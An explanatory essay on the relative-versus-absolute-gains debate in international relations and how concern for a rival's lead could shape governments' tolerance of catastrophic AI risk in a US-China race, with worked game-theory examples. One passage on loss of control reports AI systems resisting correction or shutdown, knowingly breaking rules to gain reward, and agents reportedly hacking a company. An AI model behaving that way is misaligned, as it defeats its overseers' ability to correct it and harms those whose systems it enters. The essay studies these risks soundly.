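# Relative and Absolute Gains in International Relations and Governments' Acceptance of AI Risk

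## What are relative and absolute gains, and what do they have to do with AI risk?

In international relations, a state's absolute gains are what it gains or loses itself, whatever other states get. Its relative gains are the difference between its gains and its rival's. Suppose a government has to choose between an open trade policy, which gives its own country 3 units of wealth or military power and a rival country 5, and a restrictive policy, which gives each country 2. A government that cares only about absolute gains chooses open trade, because 3 is more than 2. A government that cares only about relative gains restricts trade, even though its country gets 1 less, because open trade would leave it 2 behind its rival.

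Scholars have long disputed whether real governments care only about their own gains or also about how those gains compare with a rival's. The dispute bears on artificial intelligence because a country could probably build advanced AI faster by taking less care over safety. Doing so may improve its position against a rival, but it may also raise the chance of a disaster that harms every country, including the careless one. A government that counted only its own expected gains and losses might refuse to take that risk. The question is whether a government that also compares its gains with its rival's would take it.

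### Anarchy and the two schools

In international relations, anarchy (as distinct from disorder) means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, so the possibility of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave everyone better off. He also notes that states under anarchy have produced arms control as well as arms races, and tariff truces as well as trade wars. Anarchy alone therefore explains rather little. The political scientist Steven Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues more sharply that anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain something that varies.

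Neorealism is the theory, set out by Kenneth Waltz in 1979, that anarchy makes states care about security and relative power. Nobody will rescue a state that falls too far behind, so neorealists expect states to be wary even of a deal that benefits them if a rival gains more.

Neoliberal institutionalism, or "neoliberalism" (unrelated to the free-market doctrine), is the theory, associated with Robert Keohane, that institutions can help self-interested states cooperate under anarchy. Its adherents accept that anarchy hinders cooperation, but they think institutions can supply information and make promises more credible. The realist Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood why anarchy inhibits cooperation.

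### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Both schools reason with simple games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. Each suspect can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). The table uses Miller's numbers, interpreted here as years in prison with a minus sign. Each cell lists the row player's result first.

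| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

A suspect who confesses goes free instead of serving one year if the other stays silent, and serves five years instead of ten if the other confesses. Each suspect therefore does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and both serve five years when they could have served one. If silence stands for arms restraint and confession for an arms build-up, the table becomes the standard picture of an arms race.

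Miller calculates that over three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each player's total penalty is 15 if both always confess and only 3 if both always stay silent. But if both players know that the third round is the last, each will confess in it, and then neither has any future goodwill to protect in the second round, or in the first. Cooperation can last when nobody knows which round will be the last, because a player who betrays the other now may lose many rounds of later cooperation. This assumes that both players survive to keep playing. Miller objects that states, like mafias, can sometimes eliminate the other side, and that a game with this option is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The objection has some force for AI, since some writers think that the first state to build a vastly superhuman system could dominate all others.

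Whether states cooperate also depends on the size of the payoffs. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that states in a prisoner's dilemma are more likely to cooperate when they have little to lose from being exploited and little to gain from exploiting others, when they would gain a lot from mutual cooperation and lose a lot from mutual defection, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The security dilemma is a related problem in which the measures one state takes for its own security tend to make others less secure.

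The stag hunt has a different structure. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them keep to their posts, but any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the stag escapes. These numbers are illustrative and follow the order of preferences that Oye gives:

| | Other hunts stag | Other chases rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Chase rabbit** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each hunter wants to cooperate if the other does, because 4 is better than 3, and to defect if the other defects, because 2 is better than 0. Doubt about the other hunter is the obstacle to cooperation. With these payoffs, it makes sense for a hunter to wait for the stag only if they think the other is more than two-thirds likely to stay. Reassurance can therefore solve a stag hunt, but not a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by defecting even when certain that the other will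 cooperate.

AI development could resemble either the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma fits if a careless programme would probably succeed, because racing while the rival holds back then looks attractive. The stag hunt fits better if a careless programme would probably end in disaster for the country that runs it, because that country gains nothing by racing alone. A third possibility is Deadlock, Oye's term for a situation in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the two sides have no common interest to realise. His example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. He cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees conflict should check for Deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a chance to cooperate.

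### Why relative gains do not make the world zero-sum

Two states that care only about relative gains are playing a zero-sum game. Whatever one wins the other loses, so they have nothing to agree on. The game is not zero-sum if the states also care about other things, although people often assume that any concern for relative gains makes it so.

A state can care about both things at once. Let it value an outcome at its own payoff, minus *k* times the amount by which the rival's payoff exceeds its own:

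value = own payoff − *k* × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

The sensitivity coefficient, *k*, is the weight the state puts on the gap. When *k* is zero, only absolute gains count. In the trade example, the open policy is worth 3 − 2*k* and the restrictive one is worth 2, so the government gives up the larger absolute gain only if *k* is above one-half.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who catches a rabbit while the other goes hungry gets 3 and is also 3 ahead, so under the formula that outcome is worth 3 + 3*k*. If *k* is 0.2, this comes to 3.6, still less than the 4 from sharing the stag, and the game remains a stag hunt. Once *k* passes one-third, abandoning the other hunter becomes the best outcome, and the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is harder. But both hunters still prefer sharing the stag to chasing rabbits separately, and by as much as before, because neither is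 ahead in either case. They therefore have something to bargain over however large *k* grows. The two outcomes become equally good, and the game becomes zero-sum, only when a state puts no weight on its own payoff.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less so if the underlying game, measured in absolute gains, is not a prisoner's dilemma. The effect is also weaker with more than two competitors, because a state that turns down a good deal with one rival falls behind other states that keep making such deals. This offers limited reassurance about AI, where most discussion concerns two countries, the United States and China.

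Miller, following Wagner, defends something close to the zero-sum view. When two states divide a fixed good, such as territory, more for one is less for the other, so all gains from the division are relative. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it held, India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed was, in his terms, a dividend and not an absolute gain. This seems right about the territory itself, but it leaves out the fighting that both countries avoid if the border holds. They do not divide that benefit between them, and the same is true when two states avoid an AI disaster that would strike both.

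### What kinds of AI disaster are at issue

"Catastrophic AI risk" here means the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control over events. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable. They argue that such a race carries three dangers: that the rival wins it, that it triggers a war, and that humanity loses control of the AI. They warn that trying to build these systems first risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices" and on the rules that govern them.

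Losing the race differs from the other two losses because the rival gains whatever position the country loses. War and loss of control can be shared catastrophes, which harm both the state that caused them and its rival.

Automating armed forces could make war more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state that is losing ground might even let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI capability is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe that they would win. And a state that feared its rival was about to pull decisively ahead might strike first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would do this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.

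Loss of control would instead arise from how AI systems are trained. Developers reward the behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, and developers mostly cannot tell which goal a system has acquired. A system far more capable than people, with a goal nobody intended, would have reason to resist correction, because being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal. Even without being hostile, it could do serious harm by taking resources that people need. Rendall and colleagues point out that current systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and they cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. They also discuss misuse, including the worry that AI could help states or smaller groups invent new biological weapons.

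Scholars disagree about how likely any of this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though the survey records only opinion, and power-seeking need not end in catastrophe. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that same year and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

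If a disaster makes two countries lose the same amount, the gap between them does not change, so a government that cared only about relative gains would be indifferent to the disaster. Real governments are probably not that extreme, but how much weight a government gives to its relative position could still affect how much danger it tolerates.

### Two reasons to mind a rival's lead

A government might mind a rival's lead for its own sake, because it values standing or status (intrinsic concern), or only because the rival could use the lead to impose losses later (instrumental concern). The neorealists' case rests mostly on instrumental concern. In passages quoted in an Open University course text, Waltz says each state fears how the other will use its increased capabilities, and Grieco calls relative capabilities the basis of a state's security. Powell's (1991) *Absolute and Relative Gains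 in International Relations Theory* recast the dispute, which scholars had usually traced to different assumptions about what states prefer. On Miller's reading, Powell's later work treats the degree of concern for relative gains as an effect of the security environment, and so as something to explain.

Both kinds of concern can lead to the same choice, so an observer who saw only the decision could not tell which concern was behind it. In the trade example, a government with an intrinsic concern and a *k* of 1 values the open policy at 1 and the restrictive policy at 2, so it restricts trade. Another government might have no intrinsic concern but think there is a 10% chance that the rival will use its lead to inflict a loss of 20. The expected loss is 2, which again makes the open policy worth 1, so this government also restricts trade.

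The two governments would respond to different remedies, however. If better defences cut the chance of attack from 10% to 2%, the expected loss falls to 0.4. The government with the instrumental concern then opens its trade, but the one with the intrinsic concern does not, because it is still 2 behind. Persuading it would require changing the gap itself. For example, the rival could hand over 1, leaving both countries with 4.

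A government that fears coercion might accept a slower and safer AI programme if it had a secure nuclear deterrent, or if inspectors could confirm that its rival had slowed down too. Neither would do much to persuade a government that values being first for its own sake. That government might instead accept a joint project with shared credit, or a lead in a less dangerous field.

The two governments would also weigh a shared catastrophe differently. The one that fears coercion can compare what it could lose from a rival's lead with what it could lose from an AI disaster. It may still accept a large risk of disaster if it thinks domination by the rival would be nearly as bad. A government that values the lead for its own sake could accept the same risk even if it were sure the rival would never use a lead against it.

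## Why did neorealists and neoliberals disagree about what states want?

Neorealists and neoliberals started from nearly the same assumptions. *L'orizzonte della cooperazione* (Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi, 2001), an Italian review of the dispute, lists them: states are the main actors, no authority stands above them, each state rationally pursues its own interests, and a theorist can take those interests as given. Earlier liberals had put more weight on groups within states, ties across borders and moral ideals.

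The two schools disagreed about why anarchy makes cooperation hard. Both thought a state might turn down a good deal because the other side could break its promise. Neorealists thought a state might also refuse because the other side could keep its promise and still come out stronger. Monitoring makes broken promises easier to catch, but it doesn't reassure a government that expects its rival to honour the deal and gain more from it. An agreement to limit AI development could fail for either reason.

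### Waltz on who gains more

In Waltz's theory, states seek power to survive, not because they enjoy being ahead. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, another neorealist, reduces the theory to two assumptions: states are the key actors in an anarchic system, and their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduces from these that states will care greatly about the balance of power. They will try to be somewhat more powerful than potential rivals, which improves their chances of survival but does not guarantee it.

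Waltz argues that threats to a state's survival come from other states, and that how much harm another state can do depends on the relative strength of the two. A deal can therefore leave a state richer but less safe. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), in a passage that Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi quote, he concludes that insecure states must ask who will gain more from a deal, not just whether both will gain, because a state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other.

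Waltz's 1979 conclusion applies to states that feel insecure. Twenty years earlier, he had made the broader claim that relative gain matters more than absolute gain under anarchy. The later version allows for states that feel safe enough to ignore a gap in gains, as Belgium presumably does when it trades with the Netherlands.

Rousseau had gone further in the late 1750s. He wrote that the benefits of a general and lasting peace were certain, but that they would be real to nobody because everyone would share them. A ruler who wanted more relative power, he argued, should look for exclusive goods. Taken literally, this means that a government would see no value in avoiding a disaster that would hit its rival equally hard. But if states want above all to survive, as Waltz assumed, a government has a strong reason to avoid its own state's destruction, whatever happens to its rival.

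The weakest step in Waltz's argument is the inference that a rival can use its larger gain as an advantage. A country that gains more from trading cheese does not obviously become more dangerous. Powell later modeled when a larger gain becomes a threat.

### Repeated play and institutions

Keohane made the neoliberal case in *After Hegemony* (1984) and in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), an essay he wrote with the political scientist Robert Axelrod. They argued that states can often enforce agreements themselves because they expect to deal with each other again. A government that breaks a trade agreement this year can expect retaliation next year.

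The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Suppose that in each round a state gets 4 if it defects while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 if it cooperates alone. Each state cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for a government that is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end.

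Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Both equal 6 when δ is one-half, and cooperation is worth more when δ is higher. With these payoffs, tit for tat, a milder form of reciprocity in which each side copies the other's last move, sustains cooperation at the same minimum discount factor.

Reciprocity is hard for governments, however, because each has to notice when the other side cheats, tell a deliberate breach from a mistake, and expect the relationship to last. In a 1995 defence of the theory, Keohane and Lisa Martin argued that institutions help by providing information, making agreements easier to reach, making commitments more credible and giving states obvious points on which to coordinate. They considered realism a special case of their theory, because explaining when institutions work also explains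 when realists are right to be pessimistic.

Miller accepts that institutions do these things, but complains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that Keohane and Martin bring in institutions from outside to settle the matter, much as realists bring in anarchy. This is harsh on the repeated-game argument, which has explicit conditions: the game must have no known end, states must value the future enough, and mutual cooperation must benefit them enough compared with defection. However, the argument shows only that patient states can cooperate, not that an institution can make an impatient government patient.

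Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi report Mearsheimer's view that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. On this view, states that can safely ignore relative gains will end up cooperating anyway, and the institutions they set up result from that cooperation rather than cause it.

### Grieco's reply

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco agreed with neoliberals that institutions can protect states from cheats and free-riders, but he argued that a state may still refuse a deal after institutions have dealt with cheating. He called states "defensive positionalists", whose fundamental goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes him as expecting such a state to decline or leave an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if it believes its partners are gaining more.

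The formula for mixed concerns introduced earlier is Grieco's. He wrote it as

U = V − *k*(W − V)

where U is the value of an outcome to the state, V is its own payoff and W is its rival's.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the formula leaves mutual cooperation worth 3 and mutual defection worth 2, because neither side is ahead in either case. But a state that cheats while its rival cooperates gets 4 and is also 3 ahead, so cheating is worth 4 + 3*k*. By the same calculation as before, states can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor is at least (1 + 3*k*)/(2 + 3*k*).

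| *k* | Value of cheating a cooperative rival | Value of cooperating with a cheat | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 13 | −8 | 0.91 |

Concern for relative gains therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a round lasts a year, though, a discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an annual discount rate of 25%, and 0.91 to one of about 10%. Many governments probably discount the future less than that, at least on issues they take seriously. The required discount factor approaches 1 as *k* grows but never reaches it. So when a deal is even and both sides can detect a breach within a year, a fairly strong concern for relative gains need not prevent it.

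The table also doesn't quite fit the word "defensive". The required discount factor rises only because the formula includes a lead won by cheating as a benefit. If a state minded falling behind but put no value on being ahead, cheating would still be worth 4, and a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough at any *k*. Such a state would have more to fear from a partner it did not trust, since cooperating with a cheat would still be worth only 1 − 3*k*, but it would have no extra reason to cheat first. A government might value a lead as a margin of safety, as Waltz expected, but its rival would then have good reason to be nervous.

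Grieco's case is much stronger when deals are uneven. In the earlier trade example (3 for the state and 5 for its rival, against 2 each without the deal), the state refuses once *k* exceeds one-half, and for it the game becomes Deadlock. A longer future doesn't help, because it only adds more rounds of a deal that the state dislikes. Inspectors don't help either, because the state would refuse even if nobody cheated.

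Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi derive from the formula a general rule that a state refuses a deal when *k* exceeds its own gain divided by how much more its rival gains, with both gains measured against having no deal. In the trade example the state gains 1 and its rival gains 3, so the threshold is 1/2. If the rival gained only 1.1, the threshold would be 10, so small inequalities should rarely prevent a deal that is otherwise worth having.

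Much therefore depends on the size of *k*, which Grieco thought varied with the relationship between the states. He thought it was always above zero, even between allies, but much lower within what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of independent states that do not expect to fight one another. It rises as a relationship moves towards a state of war. A government might accept the 3-and-5 deal from an ally, for which its *k* is 0.1, but refuse it from an adversary, for which its *k* is 0.8.

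The two schools therefore expect different behaviour. According to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, neoliberals should expect agreements to work better with fewer partners, because a small group can negotiate and watch for cheating more easily. Realists should expect a state to want more partners, since this makes it less likely that one of them will gain disproportionately. The schools also differ over deals whose benefits spill from one field into another, such as an industrial agreement that also helps a country's armed forces. Neoliberals see larger absolute gains in such a deal, while Grieco sees a more dangerous gap between the partners' gains. Advanced AI lends itself to this kind of spillover, since the same systems have commercial and military uses. Grieco later tested his theory on trade negotiations between the United States and Europe.

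### Preferences or circumstances?

Grieco expects *k* to be above zero for instrumental reasons, but his formula includes *k* in what the state values, alongside the state's own payoff. The same *k* could therefore describe a state that fears for its security or one that values being ahead for its own sake.

Miller draws on Powell to criticize the debate more broadly. When economists compare a firm in a competitive market with a monopoly, they assume that both want profit and ask how their circumstances change what they do. Neorealists instead assumed different aims for states than neoliberals did. Miller concludes that the two sides disagreed about which assumption to make rather than about what states do, a question that evidence could in principle settle.

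This seems too strong. If a government stops minding a rival's gains once it feels safe, fear probably explains its earlier concern better than a desire to be ahead. If it still minds, status becomes a more likely explanation. Grieco's own claim about security communities is partly of this kind, and it implies that circumstances change *k*.

### Is the formula too soft, or the problem solvable?

Lieshout, who accepted the basic tenets of realism, thought they allowed more cooperation than Grieco claimed. He pointed out that Grieco wrote that a state refuses any deal in which its partner gains more, but under his formula the state can accept some of these deals. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 units from a deal, its partner gains 60, and the coefficient *k* is 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts the deal even though its partner gains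 more than twice as much. Grieco meant *k* to show how much harder cooperation is, but any *k* between zero and one can make cooperation easier than it would be under his verbal rule.

Where the prose and the formula conflict, the prose is probably wrong, since few governments would give up 25 units of anything merely because a partner got 26. But if one accepts the formula, knowing that states care about relative gains is not enough to predict whether a particular deal will fail. One also needs to estimate *k* and the gap in gains.

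Lieshout also complains that Grieco neglected what happens without a deal. A state might hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, but join anyway because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. It might also refuse a deal that would give it more than its partner, if it prefers its present position. Lieshout also uses the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. A driver will swerve, even though the other may gain by it, because the alternative is a crash.

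The formula can account for this if the comparison includes the harm of having no deal. Suppose the deal again gives 3 to a state and 5 to its rival, but without it both suffer a disaster worth −100. The state then refuses only if *k* is above 51.5. A certain shared disaster therefore outweighs almost any concern for relative gains. But governments seldom face a certain disaster, and the more they doubt that it will happen, the less the threat can offset an unequal deal.

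Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi challenge Grieco's argument from the neoliberal side. If cooperation creates more in total than conflict does, the state that gains more can compensate the one that gains less. Suppose both states in the 3-and-5 deal have a *k* of 1. The disadvantaged state will accept if its partner hands over at least one-third of a unit, and the partner will pay up to one and two-thirds units. Any payment between those amounts leaves both states better off, even counting relative gains.

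Otto Keck gave each state a weight *r* on its rival's resources. A state with a weight of zero cares only about absolute gains, and a state with a weight of one cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. (Grieco's coefficient *k* converts to Keck's weight as *r* = *k*/(1 + *k*), so a *k* of 1 corresponds to an *r* of one-half.) As long as the two states' weights multiply to less than one, some division of the benefits suits both. Keck concluded that the underlying difficulty is whether states can divide the benefits at all, not their concern for relative gains.

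Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi think the main reason states do not simply pay compensation is that the state due to receive it may not trust the other to pay. This is the problem of broken promises that neoliberals had already studied. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi therefore conclude that the neorealists' second obstacle to cooperation reduces to the first. They allow that some states really do want to maximise the gap between them, but they attribute this to particular disputes, not to anarchy in general.

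Their argument works well against instrumental concern. If a rival could bind itself never to exploit a lead, a state that feared only coercion would have no reason to mind the lead. But such a promise is far harder to enforce than a promise about tariffs, because a successful attack may remove the victim's power to retaliate. So even if both problems come down to trust, institutions that can solve one may not solve the other. Money may also be poor compensation for a military advantage. The argument is weaker where a state values being first for its own sake, since two states can't both be first.

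Looking further ahead can also make a state less willing to cooperate, although it makes cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi cite work on cumulative gains, where whoever wins today is more likely to win tomorrow. Suppose a deal gives a state 1 unit in each round, but also gives its rival a lead of 2 units that doubles every round. With a *k* of 0.2, the deal is worth 0.6 to the state in the first round, 0.2 in the second, −0.6 in the third and −2.2 in the fourth. The state accepts if it considers only the first round, but refuses if it considers all four and weighs them equally. A government that expects AI to speed up AI research might reason the same way about even a small lead for its rival.

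### What changes when there are more than two states?

Most of the examples so far involve two states. Snidal, replying to the realists in 1991, argued that two-state examples make concern for relative gains look more important than it usually is. A simple illustration, which is not his own model, shows why. Suppose a state cares only about relative gains and measures its gain against the average gain of all other states. It can make a deal worth 3 to itself and 3 to a partner.

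With two states, the partner is the only other state, so the average gain of the others is 3 and the deal is worth nothing. With ten states, the partner's 3 units are averaged over nine others, which gives one-third, and the deal is worth about 2.67. It is worth more because the state gains relative to the eight states left out, though not relative to its partner.

The same method works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last column of the table gives the discount factor needed for two states to cooperate when each cares only about how its payoff compares with the average of the rest.

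| Number of states | Worth of an even deal that gives each partner 3 | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | cooperation impossible |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.58 |

Adding a single state makes a large difference. A state that cares only about relative gains in a world of three behaves like a state with a *k* of 1 facing one rival. In a world of ten, it behaves like one with a *k* of 0.125. It then acts much like the self-interested state of neoliberal theory, even though it still cares only about relative gains, as the most extreme form of realism assumes.

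Snidal concluded in the paper's abstract that relative gains cannot save the realist critique of cooperation theory, though they could still affect who cooperates with whom where a few states dominate. His result concerns only the fear of unequal gains. A larger number of states can still make cooperation harder because, as Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi note, each state in a large group is more tempted to let the others do the work and enjoy the benefits anyway.

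Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the importance of relative gains in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. He thought Powell's model was more constructive, but said it left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal defended his analysis and offered another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. He said this proof did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had criticized.

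The illustration above assumes that a state compares itself equally with all the others. Real governments may not, and this can affect the result. Suppose that one of the ten states puts 90% of its attention on a single rival and divides the remaining 10% among the other eight. An even deal worth 3 to each side is then worth only 0.3 to that state if the partner is the main rival, and about 2.96 if the partner is one of the others. To sustain cooperation with the main rival in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state would need a discount factor of about 0.97, nearly as high as if the two were the only states in the world.

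Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged Snidal's result on other grounds. He argued that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute amounts. He also pointed out that the number of states now rises because existing states break up, so the new ones are smaller. With these changes, he found that concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows. He applied the argument to the break-up of the Soviet Union and to mergers of states, with the European Union as his example.

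Suppose two states each have 100 units of power. A deal worth 3 units to each raises both by 3%, so neither gains on the other. Then one state breaks up into nine equal states, and the other makes the same deal with one of them. The large state still gains 3%. Its partner gains 27% and the other eight gain nothing, so the nine gain 3% on average. The large state's advantage over that average is still zero, even though there are now ten states. In absolute units, its advantage would be 2.67, because it gains 3 and the nine gain an average of 0.33.

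Percentages make sense as a measure of gains for a government that worries about the ratio between its forces and a rival's. But a large state may not care that a country one-ninth its size has grown by a quarter. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi note that strong states can ignore small shifts that leave their supremacy intact, and that weak ones may concentrate on absolute gains because they cannot catch up. Lieshout likewise thought that differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in gains. Mosher's argument therefore seems most worrying where the smaller partner is close enough in capability to become a serious competitor.

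### Two states at the frontier of AI

The United States and China dominate frontier AI, so their dealings with each other are close to the two-state case in Snidal's result. His reassurance about cooperation depends on third states gaining ground when two others fail to agree. Few other countries are close enough in frontier AI to overtake the United States or China if the two fail to agree, so refusing a deal carries little of the penalty that his argument relies on.

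The two leading countries in AI will probably cooperate easily with their own allies but much less easily with each other. A government could share models or computing power with allies without weakening its relative position much, but sharing them with its main rival could weaken it far more. For ordinary trade, this arrangement is inefficient but tolerable. It is more worrying for a shared catastrophe, because agreements among allies do not bind the other country most able to cause one.

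If two countries received the same safety technique, and it also helped them build more capable systems, the one that was behind might gain more in percentage terms. The leader could then object to the exchange, although it looked equal in absolute terms. The follower could object to an agreement that froze both programmes, since this would preserve the leader's advantage.

The two governments could still reach an agreement. The table's result for two states assumes that they care only about the gap, which probably isn't true of either government. If *k* is finite, patient governments can sustain deals that benefit both equally as long as they can detect cheating, and they can sometimes fix unequal deals with compensation. As in the stag hunt described earlier, a modest concern for relative gains would also do less harm if both governments believed that racing ahead alone would fail.

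## When does a rival's larger gain become dangerous, according to Powell's model?

Waltz worried that a state might use its larger share of a deal against its partner, but he did not specify when this would be worth doing. Powell took up the problem in 1991 with a simple game in which a state loses something by using force. A rival's larger gain is dangerous if it lets the rival win more by fighting than it would lose. When the losses from fighting would be too large, the state that got less has no reason to mind its rival's larger gain.

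### States that only want more for themselves

Powell's model has two states, and each cares only about its own absolute gains. Both can benefit from cooperating, but one may gain more than the other. They can also use force, and a state that has gained more can use that advantage against the other. Each state therefore has to consider, before it cooperates, what its partner might later do with its gains.

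If states would lose enough by fighting, neither would attack even after gaining more than the other. Each can then judge a deal by its own gain, and cooperation is feasible, as neoliberals expect. If they would lose little by fighting, a state that falls behind risks being attacked, so it will turn down some deals that would make it richer, as neorealists expect. Powell concludes that many of the differences between the two schools are special cases of one model.

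Anarchy, the lack of a higher authority to protect states, is the same whether or not war is expensive, and so are the states' aims. Only the constraints on the states differ, so the model can explain why concern for relative gains varies, which anarchy alone cannot explain.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Powell. The earlier trade deal gives a state 3 and its rival 5, while without it each gets 2. A future worth 20 is then at stake between the two countries. If they stay at peace, each gets 10. If either attacks, the winner takes all 20 and each side loses 2 in the fighting. Each government considers only the total it expects to get itself, today and later.

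Without the deal, the two are evenly matched. An attack is worth 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8, which is less than the 10 from peace, so neither side attacks. Each ends up with 2 + 10 = 12.

Suppose the states make the deal and the rival spends its extra 2 units on its army, raising its chance of winning a war to 0.7. An attack is now worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 to the rival, so it attacks. The other state can expect only 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 from the war. Its total with the deal would be 3 + 4 = 7, compared with 12 without it, so it refuses the deal.

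Now suppose that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 6. With a 0.7 chance of winning, the rival would get 0.7 × 20 − 6 = 8 from an attack, less than the 10 it gets from peace. The rival stays at peace, so the other state gets 3 + 10 = 13 and accepts the deal. That state falls 2 behind in both cases, but the gap matters only when the losses from fighting are small.

More generally, the rival attacks if its chance of winning is above 0.5 + *c*/20, where *c* is the cost of fighting. The table assumes that each unit of lead adds 0.1 to that chance, and that a rival stays at peace if it would gain no more by attacking.

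| Cost of fighting to each side | Chance of winning above which the rival attacks | Largest lead that is safe | Does the state accept the 3-and-5 deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.80 | 3 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.00 | Any | Yes |

In the last row, war isn't worth fighting even if victory is certain, so the state can ignore its rival's lead. A country whose nuclear arsenal would survive any attack may be in roughly this position with respect to invasion.

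The table gives both sides the same cost of fighting, but the rival considers only its own cost when deciding whether to attack. If fighting costs the rival 2 and the other state 6, the rival still attacks when it has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the other state's expected payoff from war falls to zero. If the costs are reversed, the rival does not attack. A state therefore gains more safety by raising its rival's cost of fighting than by lowering its own.

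The size of the stakes also matters, because a cost that deters an attack when the stakes are small can be too low when they are large. If the shared future were worth 40 instead of 20, an attack with a 0.7 chance of success and a cost of 6 would be worth 22 to the rival, compared with 20 from peace.

When fighting costs 2, both governments would like the rival to promise not to attack. If the rival kept the promise, the state would get 13 and the rival 15, both more than the 12 each gets without a deal. But once the rival is ahead, attacking is worth 12 to it and keeping the promise is worth only 10. The state can foresee this, so it does not believe the promise. Inspectors would not help either, because the rival would attack openly.

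### An effect rather than a cause

Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, argued against building concern for relative gains into a state's preferences. Grieco had claimed that a state's utility function must contain one term for absolute gains and another for relative gains. Powell replied that this may be true of a particular model but not of all models. His own model is a counterexample, since its states' preferences put no weight on the gap between their gains and a rival's, yet the states still worry about that gap when fighting would do them little harm.

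Powell allowed that one could read Grieco's formula as a reduced form, a shorthand that gives the result of a fuller model without its workings. In the worked example, when fighting costs 2, the deal reduces what the state can expect from the future by 6 (from 10 to 4). The gap is 2, so the state behaves as if its *k*, the weight on the gap, were 3. When fighting costs 6, the deal does not reduce what the state can expect from the future, so the state behaves as if its *k* were zero, even though its preferences have not changed.

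Powell doubted that Grieco saw the formula this way, because Grieco seemed to claim that it held for all models. This may be slightly unfair to Grieco, who did expect *k* to vary with the relationship between two states. But we can't tell from his formula how much *k* will change when, for example, one of them acquires nuclear weapons.

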